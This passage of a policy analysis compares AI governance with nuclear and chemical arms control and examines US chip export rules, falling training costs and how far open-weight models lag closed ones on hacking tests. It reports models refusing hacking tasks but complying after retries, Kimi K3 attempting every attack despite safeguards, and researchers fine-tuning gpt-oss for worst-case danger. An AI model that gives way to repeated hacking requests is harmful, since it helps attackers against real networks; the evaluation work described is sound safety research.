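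Governments pass the declarations to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague, whose inspectors visit declared plants. A member that suspects another of cheating can demand a "challenge inspection" of any site at short notice, though no country did so in the Convention's first 25 years. By 2023, the members had destroyed all the stockpiles they had declared, more than 70,000 tonnes. Destroying declared stockpiles does not guarantee that a member has no chemical weapons. Syria joined in 2013, handed over its declared stockpile and then went on using chemical weapons.

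A general purpose criterion for AI would make it an offence to build, adapt or use a model in order to cause mass harm, whatever the model's size and whoever made it. The rule would not become outdated as training got cheaper. A hospital could still download a capable model, but police could arrest someone for training a model to use in an attack before the attack happened. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires its members to make chemical weapons a crime for everyone in their territory, so making nerve gas is a crime whether the maker gets help from a chatbot or a textbook.

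The rule would be much harder to enforce in advance for AI than for chemicals. The amount of a chemical that someone holds is evidence of what they plan to do with it. An ink company with a hundred times more thiodiglycol than its ink requires would look suspicious. But a vaccine researcher and a terrorist who download the same open-weight model have identical files. The threat of prosecution would also do little to deter a terrorist who intends to die in the attack.

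A purpose-based rule could require a company that hosts a model to investigate an anonymous customer who keeps asking how to make a virus more contagious. But many requests would reveal little about the customer's purpose, as in Narayanan and Kapoor's example of the persuasive email.

The Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules would also be hard to apply to AI. A small model trained only to design poisons could go in Schedule 1 without much loss. A frontier model that can design poisons and also do a company's accounts would belong in Schedule 1 for its danger and Schedule 3 for its usefulness. The Convention seldom faces this problem. VX, for example, has little use except as a weapon. A treaty could list capabilities instead of models, but this would help only with hosted models, where a company can reserve the listed capabilities for verified customers.

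### Seven features compared

| Feature | Nuclear weapons | Chemical weapons | AI models with dangerous capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical bottleneck | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Certain precursors, many of them ordinary industrial goods | Large numbers of advanced chips to train a frontier model, far fewer to run it |
| Cost of copying | A second bomb needs as much material as the first | A second batch needs fresh chemicals | Almost nothing for the file, though each running copy needs chips |
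| Visibility | Reactors are conspicuous; small centrifuge plants are easier to hide | A weapons workshop can look like an ordinary chemical plant | Large data centres are conspicuous; a file and a few servers are not |
| Separating civilian from harmful use | Partly possible, by measuring enrichment | Easy for VX, hard for chlorine | Hard, since the same weights serve both |
| Who develops it | Mostly governments | Governments, and at least one cult; private industry makes most precursors | Mostly private companies |
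| Reversing the spread | Possible: South Africa dismantled its bombs | Possible for stockpiles, not for recipes | Possible for hosted access, not for published weights |
| Required input over time | Nearly constant | Nearly constant | Falling |

AI is closer to chemical weapons than to nuclear ones on most of these features, but the chemical comparison also fails in an important way. Recipes for nerve agents have circulated for decades, and the Chemical Weapons Convention controls the chemicals they require rather than recalling the recipes. A model's weights are more like the recipe, because people can copy them without using anything up.

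How far the comparison holds depends on the kind of harm. A terrorist who gets instructions for a chemical weapon from a model still needs the chemicals, but a criminal who uses a model to break into a power company's systems needs only computers and an internet connection. For cyberattacks, the only possible equivalent of uranium is the computing power that runs the model.

The last row of the table is about how long a control can stay effective. Nuclear inspectors have used nearly the same significant quantities for decades because the physics of a chain reaction has not changed. Centrifuges have, however, made enrichment plants smaller and cheaper than those of the 1940s. For AI, the computing power needed for a given capability falls over time, which leads to the farmhouse inspections in Toner's thought experiment.

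### What researchers use the nuclear comparison for

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for advice about AI. They deal with four problems: the early years of a transformative technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and treaties, and safety rules within a country. Hatz finds that these works often use the comparison for purposes other than recommending that a nuclear institution be copied.

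The comparison is useful partly because theories of deterrence and arms control give people precise words to describe a rivalry, including how the AI rivalry differs from the Cold War. For example, Hendrycks and colleagues' Mutual Assured AI Malfunction adapts the idea of mutual assured destruction.

Researchers also look for mistakes to avoid. In 1946, the United States presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, under which an international body would have controlled all dangerous nuclear activities. Boudreaux and colleagues write that the Soviet Union rejected the plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and they infer that rivals will also reject an AI agreement that locks in one country's lead. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that because Soviet spies got into the Manhattan Project despite its heavy secrecy, an AI developer can't assume that its rivals will stay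 far behind while it works on safety.

The last use of the comparison is to make radical proposals respectable. The physicist Niels Bohr proposed international control of atomic energy to Churchill and Roosevelt, and governments seriously discussed such ideas for a few years after the war. Someone who now suggests an international monopoly on the largest AI computing clusters can at least point out that governments once considered something similar.

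The same researchers note that AI differs from nuclear and chemical weapons because it is software, private companies lead its development, and it changes faster than international institutions do. They add that no event has yet produced the kind of agreement about its dangers that followed Hiroshima. Proposals for an "IAEA for AI" get the most criticism, partly because the IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules on material that is much easier to track than software. Baker, who studied the verification of nuclear treaties, is more hopeful. He thinks verifying an AI treaty would be no harder than the problems nuclear inspectors have overcome, if inspectors check chips and governments develop the methods in advance.

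Hatz argues that the comparison is useful despite the differences, since it is worth learning that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. This is a fair reason to study nuclear history, but it doesn't support citing the IAEA as evidence that AI controls would work, because on this view the comparison is useful even if the two cases differ. The review also selected works that drew lessons from a nuclear case and made recommendations for AI. Researchers who consider the comparison pointless had little reason to write such a work, so the 43 works can't be used to estimate how common that opinion is.

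The history also suggests that the scarcity of a key material was not enough to make nuclear control possible. Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the NPT became possible only when the two superpowers were vulnerable to each other and both saw an advantage in keeping the number of nuclear powers small. They doubt that a comparable AI agreement is likely until the major powers agree on what a stable situation would be. A government that wants to act sooner has to use the controls it can impose on its own, which for the United States are mostly controls on chips.

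### Chips to train a model and chips to run one

Hendrycks and colleagues give AI chips the strategic weight that uranium had in the nuclear era. The comparison is quite good for training frontier models. The Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which explains one of the American government's chip rules, calls advanced chips necessary for developing military AI because of the processing power it needs. Only a few companies can make these chips. They are easier to account for than plutonium, which can collect in pipes, because they are separate objects with serial numbers. However, chips are not radioactive, so a hidden one is harder to detect, as Sastry and colleagues, whose work is in Hatz's review, point out even though they favour controlling compute.

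They also point out that nuclear technology has no direct parallel to publishing a model's weights. Once the weights are public, the number of chips needed to run the model is at least as important as the number needed to train it. Kimi K3, for example, takes up about 2.8 terabytes, and an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, has 80 gigabytes of memory. Thirty-five H100s could hold the weights, and five standard eight-chip servers, with 40 chips in total, would leave some memory for computation. Running one very large model takes hundreds or thousands of times fewer chips than training a frontier model, and smaller models need fewer still.

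Chips still limit how much a person can do with a model. A gang with five servers can search a few programs for flaws at a time, while a government with 50,000 chips can search a great many and also run its own defences. Controls on chips can therefore limit how much people use a model, but they can't do much about misuse that needs only a few good answers, such as advice on growing a pathogen.

The number of chips is also a poor measure of how much AI they can run. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026) ("Total AI chip capacity grew 4.6-fold in a year"), a Russian news report, describes an estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI of how many requests all the AI chips ever sold could serve at once if they were running AI agents. Agents work through long tasks and must keep a lot of text in memory. This capacity grew 4.6-fold between the second quarters of 2025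 and 2026, while the chips' peak speed on 8-bit arithmetic grew only 2.6-fold. One of Nvidia's GB300 chips could do the work of eight H200s, a slightly older model, mainly because of differences in memory and in the links between chips. These figures are theoretical, and when Epoch checked them against Kimi K3, the GB300 managed about half the predicted output. Even if the true advantage is smaller than eightfold, an inspector who counted only chips, or only peak speed, would miss part of the growth.

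### American chip controls in late 2026

The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since October 2022, but has changed its policy several times. In January 2025, the Biden administration introduced the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences for chips worldwide. The rule also created controls on the weights of closed models, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). In May 2025, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. It relaxed an older rule in January 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* replaced a presumption against selling the H200 to China with case-by-case review.

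The controls had a large gap because a Chinese company that could not buy a chip could rent one in a third country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that officials confirmed in guidance of 31 May 2026 that exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to companies headquartered in China, wherever the companies are located. It was less clear whether these companies could use chips that someone else owned.

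Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, an exporter needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that rents "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12,000,000 units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, the figure in ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*.

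This threshold is the nearest thing in American AI policy to a significant quantity. But the IAEA based its 8 kg figure on what it takes to build a bomb, whereas no particular dangerous ability begins at 760 chips. That is far too few chips to train a frontier model, but about 19 times as many as it takes to run one copy of Kimi K3. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's stated aim of undermining the ability of companies in countries of concern to train advanced models. ChinaTalk notes that the threshold is also low enough to catch large operations that only run them. The rule does not cover a gang in Europe that rents five servers, because its location and the size of its rental each exclude it.

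The BIS rule on remote access to advanced computing resembles nuclear safeguards in that it still applies after the goods are sold. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation if their owner starts renting them to a Chinese company. But the rule relies on companies' paperwork, whereas the IAEA sends inspectors. The exporter must keep records of how the data centre checks its customers, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign.

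The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Commerce Department sees an unusually high risk that someone will pass them on. It formally repeals the Diffusion Rule, including, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the control on model weights. Nobody was enforcing that control, so repealing it changes little in practice, but it leaves American policy even more dependent on chip controls.

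It is uncertain how much the new rule will slow China. ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad make up about a fifth of China's AI computing power, and a third of what it can use to train its most advanced models. It calls these figures illustrative, and in April it had put the overall share at more than a third. In its model, each additional ten percentage points of rented power that the rule stops would delay the growth of China's frontier computing power by slightly over a month by the end of 2028. This estimate covers only computing power, and distillation or stolen weights could keep the gap in capability smaller. Even on a favourable estimate, the rule would delay China by months, which is useful to someone like Toner who wants time to prepare, but is much less than the NPT achieved with uranium.

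The rule contains a small purpose-based exemption, which illustrates the trouble with such rules. A data centre needs no licence for computing power that its Chinese customers use only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the next video or product to show someone. The same chips could train a language model overnight. The company that runs the two largest sites in Johor, a Malaysian state with many data centres, gets 69% of its revenue from one customer, which ChinaTalk believes to be ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. ByteDance uses recommender systems heavily and also builds advanced AI models, so officials will have to decide how to tell which purpose the chips are being used for. The rule also doesn't currently cover Chinese companies that rent computing power inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects a correction.

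Enforcement is also uncertain. The Commerce Department resisted issuing the rule and must now enforce it, according to Asianet Newsable's *New US Rules Restrict AI Chip Exports To China And Embargoed Nations*. The department's legal authority is unsettled too. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says the department used to advise companies that export law did not cover providing computing power as a service, and had supported a bill to change this. Meanwhile, restricted chips have been reaching China itself. Berlinski's *The Serial Number* cites a Bloomberg report that a Shanghai company offered a rack of 72 of Nvidia's most powerful chips as security for a $14 million loan. By the earlier calculation, the rack would be more than enough to run Kimi K3. Journalists found the rack because the company had put its serial number on the loan application.

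Congress may soon require something closer to inspection. By 3 December 2026, its leaders had agreed to attach three chip bills to the annual defence bill, which had not yet passed, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. One of them, the Chip Security Act, would require a way to verify where exported chips are, through visits, statements from the owner, or signals from the chips. The semiconductor industry's association called such requirements "potentially infeasible". But a congressman who supports the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment.

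In the blog post *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026), who claims no legal expertise, points out a weakness in a March version of the Act's text. It mentions "periodic" visits but does not require them to be unannounced, and an owner who knows the date of a visit can move the chips before the auditors arrive. Nuclear inspectors can arrive at short notice, which helps prevent this kind of evasion.

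## How fast a capability becomes cheap and widely available

The faster the cost of training falls, the sooner chip controls stop holding back a dangerous capability. But a gang could get a model with that capability before it can afford to train one, if a company publishes one first. Researchers therefore measure both how fast the cost of a given capability falls and the capability lag, the time between the first model to reach a capability and the first open-weight model to match it.

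### Why a capability gets cheaper

In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) treat training as two conversions. An investment of i dollars buys compute, b = f_h(i), at a rate that depends on the price of hardware. That compute produces a level of performance, p = f_a(b), which depends on how efficient the training methods are, so p = f_a(f_h(i)). Chips get cheaper per operation, and researchers find methods that need fewer operations, so the same money buys more performance every year.

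Greater training efficiency has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The performance effect is that a given sum buys better performance. Suppose efficiency improves sixfold in a year. A developer with $10 million can now train a model that used to cost $60 million, but a developer with $60 million can train one that would have cost $360 million the year before, so the richer developer is still ahead.

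That is why large investors usually reach a new capability first. They have also increased their spending faster than everyone else, and they employ many talented researchers whose improvements they can keep secret. In Pilz and colleagues' basic model, everyone benefits equally from new methods. If the leaders keep their methods secret, others catch up more slowly than the model predicts.

The leaders' advantage shrinks when performance approaches a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits has been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so even a very rich developer can't make it much better, and many others can match it. Some dangerous uses may have a similar ceiling. If a model can already guide a novice through every step of making a pathogen, a newer model from a leading company would add little for that purpose.

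Pilz and colleagues also distinguish performance, which can be measured directly, from capability. How accurately a language model predicts the next word is a measure of performance, while solving programming problems is a capability. A capability may appear abruptly as performance improves. Even if costs fall steadily, many developers could therefore suddenly afford a model with an ability that nobody expected so soon.

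### From $100 million to $1 million

If the cost of reaching a capability falls by the same factor g every year, then

cost(t) = initial cost / g^t,

where t is in years. The time it takes for the cost to fall a hundredfold is ln 100 / ln g. The table applies this to a capability that costs $100 million when the first developer reaches it.

| Yearly factor g | Cost after six months | Time until it costs $10 million | Time until it costs $1 million |
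|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $58 million | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 | $41 million | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 | $25 million | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |

Ho and co-authors estimate that the compute needed to reach a given language model capability falls by about 3x a year. In December 2025, Epoch AI estimated about 6x, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American group that works on the dangers of advanced AI, estimated about 16x. These figures span the published estimates. At the lowest rate, a government would have two and a half more years than at the highest in which it could still control the capability by watching large data centres.

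The older figures in Pilz and colleagues' paper are mostly near the low end. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled pictures, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, a fall of about 3.8x a year. OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price, a fall of about 3.2x a year. Between 2012 and 2019, better algorithms cut the compute needed to match an early image classifier by 97.7%, or only about 1.7x a year.

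Such estimates differ partly because some cover only algorithms, while others include cheaper hardware. The operations per dollar of AI chips have roughly doubled every two years, or about 1.4x a year. If algorithms also improve 3x a year, the cost in dollars falls about 4.2x a year, and the hundredfold fall takes 3.2 years instead of the 4.2 years it would take through algorithms alone.

Estimates also depend on what researchers count as equal capability. A new model may match an old one on a popular test but be worse at everything else, perhaps because its developer trained it for that test. The estimate then overstates the fall in cost. If a cheap model learned from the answers of an expensive one, its low cost doesn't show what the capability would have cost without the expensive model. Part of the measured progress may therefore be available only to developers who can train on a more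 expensive model's answers.

The formula also describes an average over many developers and years, so it can't predict when a particular group will succeed. The $1 million covers the computing for a successful training run, but not failed runs, data or engineers. Pilz and colleagues note that training a large model is a sophisticated engineering task. A gang of two programmers with $1 million would probably fail where an experienced company would succeed.

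### Skipping the training cost

Downloading published weights avoids the training cost, so a group can get a capability much sooner. At the rates in the table, a gang would have to wait years before it could train last year's best model, and even then it would need a lot of money. If a rich company publishes the weights of an equally good model after six months, the gang can download them then.

The table also shows that falling costs can't explain such a short lag by themselves. After half a year, matching a $100 million model would still cost between $25 million and $58 million. The developers of the leading open-weight models must therefore be large investors too, or have help from distillation, or both. Z.ai, the Chinese company behind the GLM models, had revenue of $105 million in 2025 and a market value of about $65 billion in July 2026, according to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2*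 (2026). (CAISI is the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models.)

How soon a capability becomes widely available depends mostly on whether and when a few companies publish their best models. The wait could grow from months to years if they all stopped publishing, or shrink to almost nothing if they published sooner, regardless of the cost of training.

### How testers date an open-weight model

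To measure the capability lag, a tester gives the same tasks to an open-weight model and to a series of older closed-weight models. The tester then finds the earliest closed model that did about as well and counts the months between the two releases. If an open-weight model from June matches closed models from February and April, but not one from the previous November, it is four months behind.

The method needs a good series of older models and tasks of suitable difficulty. If the tester had left out the February model, the open-weight model would seem only two months behind. On a test that nearly every recent model passes, the open-weight model will match the newest closed one and appear to have no lag.

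CAISI's report on GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, includes both easy and difficult tests. On a set of advanced high-school mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 99.5%. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% and Mythos Preview scored 80.1%. PortBench is private, so no developer can have trained a model on its tasks. Z.ai had claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but on CAISI's own software test it was significantly below even the older Opus 4.6.

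CAISI combines the results of many tests using item response theory, which estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together. A model gets more credit for solving a task that other models fail. On this scale, GLM-5.2 was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, a lag of six months. On hacking alone, it was similar to Opus 4.6, from February 2026, a lag of four months.

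A fixed set of tests also becomes less informative over time. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) call it a mistake to use one set for all models, since each benchmark reflects the period in which it was made. Old tests become too easy to separate the best models, and new tests are too hard to separate the old models. If testers keep using old tests, open-weight models will seem to catch up even when the leading models are widening their lead on harder tasks.

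### AISI's tests of hacking ability

The most detailed public measurement of the lag for a dangerous capability is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI tested GLM-5.2 and V4-Pro (from DeepSeek, another Chinese company) because they were candidates for the best open-weight model at hacking. It compared them with closed models including Opus 4.5 (from November 2025), Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

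AISI used 70 fairly short tasks, each of which tests a specific skill such as finding and exploiting a flaw, attacking a website, breaking a cipher, or working out what a program does without its source code. Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background but little experience of security. Another 25 suit someone with about one to three years' experience, 19 need three to ten years, and 8 need more than ten. Each model had five attempts at each task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. (Tokens are the fragments of words that a model reads and writes.)

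At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were both released four months earlier. V4-Pro did about as well as Opus 4.5, which was released five months earlier.

AISI also runs longer tests, in which a model must attack a simulated network from start to finish without help. The main one, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network of about 20 computers. The attack has 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 until step 11 and then stalled. Overall, it got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't among the best models at hacking even when it came out.

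AISI summarises these results as a lag of 4 to 7 months. The 4 comes from GLM-5.2's short tasks and the 7 from its network attacks, so the range is not a margin of error around a single estimate. It also does not cover V4-Pro, whose lag in the network attack was more than 7 months.

AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so it seems to have shortened. AISI chose its 70 tasks from a larger set of 96 to allow this comparison, which makes the trend more credible than one based on different tests. But it hasn't published the 2025 results in detail, and the new figure depends heavily on one model. If Z.ai had released GLM-5.2 two months later, the lag on short tasks would have been six months instead of four.

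The measurement has other limits. AISI didn't look for special prompts or settings that would improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably slightly underestimates them. The simulated networks have no defenders watching for intruders, and setting off an alarm carries no penalty. AISI considers the network attacks weaker evidence about the lag than the short tasks because it has fewer of them. When a model stalls during a network attack, the result also doesn't show whether it lacked the hacking skill for the next step or lost track of a long job. And the results concern only hacking, so they don't show how far behind open-weight models are in biology.

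Safeguards hardly affected the tests. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, mostly when AISI asked it to analyse a program without the source code, but it usually complied after a few more tries.

### Kimi K3

AISI's study ended before Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3. A week after Moonshot announced the model, UK AISI / CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of its hacking ability. On "The Last Ones", Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while GLM-5.2 had reached step 11. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one run out of ten, while the two best closed models completed it in six and seven runs out of ten.

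The joint assessment also used ExploitBench, a set of 41 real flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. For each flaw, the model has to build the most powerful attack it can, with partial credit for steps such as crashing the program or reading off-limits memory. The most powerful attack is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker make the program run any instructions. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2 and 76% for the leading American models, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. Kimi K3 never achieved arbitrary code execution, while the leading models did so for an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

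Kimi K3 was the best open-weight model of its time on both tests, but it scored far below the best closed models. The assessment doesn't estimate this gap in months. It also calls its results preliminary, and Kimi K3's overall hacking score on CAISI's scale is based on ExploitBench alone.

The Decoder suggests that Moonshot may have trained Kimi K3 partly on answers from Anthropic's models, whose safeguards block advanced hacking requests. This could explain why Kimi K3 does better on general tests than on tests of building attacks, but it is an inference from the scores.

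UK AISI / CAISI switched off the system-level safeguards on the American models to measure what they could do at their best. This is the right way to measure how far ahead the leading developers are. But the public can only use those models with the safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3 attempted every attack despite its own safeguards, so anyone can use it for hacking. For a criminal choosing between Kimi K3 and a hosted American model, the difference in useful help is smaller than the scores suggest, and Kimi K3 may even be the better choice.

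### The Vals network tests

In November 2026, WIRED reported on tests by Vals, a company that evaluates AI models. (The Romanian news agency Mediafax gives a fairly full account of the article.) Vals built two simulated networks. In one, a model had to break in through a company's public website. In the other, it had to break into one company's network and use that access to get into another's.

The Geek's *DeepSeek сравнялась с закрытой моделью OpenAI в части задач по взлому сетей* ("DeepSeek matched OpenAI's closed model on some network-hacking tasks") compares two models' attacks on two networks. GPT-6 Sol Daybreak, which OpenAI offers only to approved partners, achieved an average of about 81% of the goals, and an open-weight DeepSeek model achieved 73%. In the harder attack, through one company into another, the OpenAI model achieved 27 of 31 goals (87%) and the DeepSeek model achieved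 21 (68%).

If the averages give both networks equal weight, the OpenAI model achieved about 75% of the goals in the easier attack and DeepSeek about 78%. DeepSeek's average was 8 percentage points lower, but on that assumption it was slightly ahead in the easier attack and 19 points behind in the harder one.

Vals compared an open-weight model, DeepSeek, with one current closed model. This gives the difference in their scores on a particular date, but doesn't show that the lag between them is very short. To measure the lag in months, Vals would have to run older closed models on the same networks and find the earliest one that matches DeepSeek. Two networks are also too few to show that DeepSeek would do as well elsewhere. Alex Zenla, a co-founder of the security company Edera, warns that American laboratories may also have better unreleased systems.

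### The price of an attempt

The open-weight models were also much cheaper to use. According to Mediafax, an attempt in the Vals tests cost $2 to $3 with DeepSeek and $17 to $46 with GPT-6 Sol. In AISI's tests, a 100-million-token run of "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. On short tasks that both models always solved, V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. AISI calculated these costs from the developers' advertised prices, but it ran the open-weight models elsewhere, so its real costs may have differed.

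AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but an attacker's budget is in money, so a fair comparison also has to account for price. One run with Opus costs $85, which would pay for about 71 runs with V4-Pro. If each V4-Pro run had an independent 2% chance of completing an attack, the chance of at least one success in 71 runs would be 76%. But some attacks may have later steps that V4-Pro can't do, in which case more runs wouldn't help. A real company might also notice the first few failed attempts and fix the weakness the model was trying to exploit.

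When attempts often fail, the cost per success is more informative than the cost per attempt. Suppose a cheap model costs $50 per attempt and succeeds one time in ten, while an expensive one costs $85 and succeeds six times in ten. On average, a success costs $500 with the cheap model and about $142 with the expensive one. Low prices help an attacker most when the cheap model can do the task reliably.

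### Close on short tasks, far behind on long ones

By late 2026, published figures for the lag of open-weight models ranged from about three months to more than seven. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry's analysis for Epoch AI, gives 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3, Z.ai's successor to GLM-5.2. For general ability, Epoch AI had estimated about four months in May 2026. On 3 December 2026, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind and Amazon Ergo 177 days behind.

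| Tester | Open-weight model | What the test covers | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 | Long network attacks | Nearly 7 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| AISI | DeepSeek V4-Pro | Long network attacks | More than 7 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking, several tests combined | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 months |
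| Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking, combined index | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro | General ability | About 3 months |

Testers disagree on whether open-weight models are further behind in hacking than in general capability. CAISI found a shorter lag for hacking, while Epoch AI's two estimates suggest a longer one. The figures concern different models, so they don't strictly contradict each other, but none of them can be taken as the lag for open-weight models as a whole.

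Much of the disagreement comes from the length of the tasks. V4-Pro is the clearest example, since it matched Opus 4.5 on AISI's short tasks but did worse than the older and weaker Sonnet 4.5 in a long attack. Small differences in reliability, which a test of single steps would barely show, add up over many steps. If an attack has 32 steps and one mistake ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete the attack in 72% of attempts, compared with 19% for a model that gets each step right 95% of the time.

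In a real attack, though, a model can often notice a mistake and try again, and models also differ in how well they do this. *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI models, reports that GLM-5.2 often completed the early stages of a long attack but never finished one. Kimi K3 was better at recovering from failed approaches and keeping track of what it had already done. On Irregular's harder tests, which ask for original research into vulnerabilities, Kimi K3 made progress but didn't solve any.

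GLM-5.3 later completed 3 of Irregular's 13 multi-stage attacks at least once, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This is a generous standard. It shows that the model can sometimes complete an entire attack, which matters if the attacker can keep trying, but not how often it fails.

Open-weight models can even outperform closed ones if other software does the planning. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* describes a November 2026 test by the Israeli company A Security, which built several websites and hid 14 flaws in each. Its own system of four agents gave each model the same 100 leads to investigate. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run, more than any of the five closed models. Judged by this test alone, open-weight models would have no lag.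 But the closed models came only from Google, xAI and OpenAI, not Anthropic. A Security's system also did much of the work of dividing up the attack, a task at which open-weight models have tended to do worse.

A criminal could write similar software. If it worked well, results on short tasks would better predict what he could do with an open-weight model, while results on long unaided attacks would become less informative.

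### Token limits and effort

A strict token limit can make a slow but capable model look incapable. AISI checked for this by raising the limit to 50 million tokens per task and using all 96 of its short tasks. The open-weight models still matched the same closed ones, so the limit doesn't seem to explain the result. The limit may matter more in long attacks, though extra tokens only help a model that is still making progress when it reaches the limit.

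Results also depend on how hard the tester tries to bring out a model's abilities. CAISI used a few lines of instructions from Z.ai for its mathematics tests, and without them GLM-5.2's scores were 5% to 10% lower. An attacker who needs a model for one purpose may put in far more effort than a tester who has to assess many models in a few weeks.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's open-weight model, gpt-oss, to be as dangerous as they could make it. For biology, they let the model browse the web and rewarded it for doing well on tasks related to creating a threat. For hacking, they trained it on "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text. AISI did nothing like this with GLM-5.2. A lag measured with unmodified models may therefore overstate the lag a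 skilled attacker would face, though similar training might also improve the closed models.

### When the clock starts

A developer usually has a capability for some time before the public can use it. Suppose a company finishes training a model in January, offers it to selected partners in April and sells it to everyone in June. If an open-weight model matches it in October, the open-weight model is nine months behind measured from the end of training, six from the restricted release and four from the public one. All three figures are correct, so a writer can make open-weight models seem close or distant by choosing which one to report.

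The right starting date for measuring the lag depends on what the measurement is for. The time that selected defenders have to use a model before attackers get an equivalent starts at the restricted release. For other defenders, it starts at the public release. Measuring how far ahead the leading companies are requires counting from the end of training, but outsiders often don't know when that was.

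The end date can also be unclear. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and promised the weights by 27 July, so nobody could download them for up to 11 days. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 only to selected security partners. Such delays are short, but 11 days is more than a tenth of Raschka's 93 days.

Even with carefully chosen dates, a past lag doesn't reliably predict future ones. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will repeat the jumps in hacking ability that it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. A measured lag includes only capabilities that open-weight models have already matched. The capabilities that take longest to match are missing until somebody matches them, so the figures can understate how long matching usually takes.

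Open-weight models can also be fewer months behind the best closed models but further behind in ability. On CAISI's scale, a gain of 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise a 50% chance of success to about 91%. Suppose the best closed models used to gain 20 points a month and open-weight models were eight months behind, a difference of 160 points. If the best closed models now gain 50 points a month and the lag is five months, the difference has grown to 250 points, but defenders have less time before open-weight models reach today's frontier.

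## Whether limits on access hold

A lag of several months gives defenders time to prepare only if attackers can't get the closed model or its abilities sooner through theft, a leak or an ordinary account.

### A leak from approved researchers

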